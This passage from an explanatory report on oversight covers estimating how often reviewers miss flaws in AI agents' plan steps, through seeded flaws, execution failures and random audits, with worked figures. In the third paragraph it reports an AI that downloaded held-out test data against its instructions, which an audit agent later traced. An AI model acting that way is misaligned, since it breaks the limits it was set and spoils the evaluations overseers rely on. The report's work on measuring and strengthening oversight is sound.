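Testers can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody recognizes. If such flaws make up a share *q* of real flaws, and reviewers always miss them, the true miss rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*, where *m* is the miss rate for seeded flaws. If *q* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.30, the true rate is 0.37. With the same *q*, the true rate would still be at least 0.1 even if a reviewer caught all 299 seeded flaws. The table of sample sizes therefore applies only to the kinds of flaw in the test.

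Some of the flaws that reviewers miss will show up when the plans run. Suppose that in a year reviewers correctly reject 45 flawed steps, and 15 flawed steps that they approved cause trouble in execution. The miss rate is at least 15/60, or 0.25, and higher if some missed flaws have yet to cause trouble. The flaw in step 31, for example, does no visible harm until the next billing run. If only half of the missed flaws have surfaced, the miss rate is 30/75, or 0.40.

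To count such flaws, someone has to trace each problem back to the step that caused it. Queen and colleagues could do this because their system saves a record of every action. In one project, an audit agent examining predictions found that the AI had downloaded the held-out test data, against its instructions, and identified the round of work in which this happened. The researchers then reran the project from the last good checkpoint. A company that finds a new kind of flaw this way can add it to the next round of seeding.

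A company that can't wait for failures can audit a random sample of approved steps, investigating each more thoroughly than any reviewer has time to. Suppose reviewers have approved 10,000 steps and correctly rejected 120 flawed ones, and an audit of 500 approved steps finds 4 that are flawed. That implies about 80 flawed steps among the 10,000 approved, and a miss rate of 80/(80 + 120), or 0.40. Because the audit found only 4 flawed steps, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.63. The auditors will also have missed some flaws.
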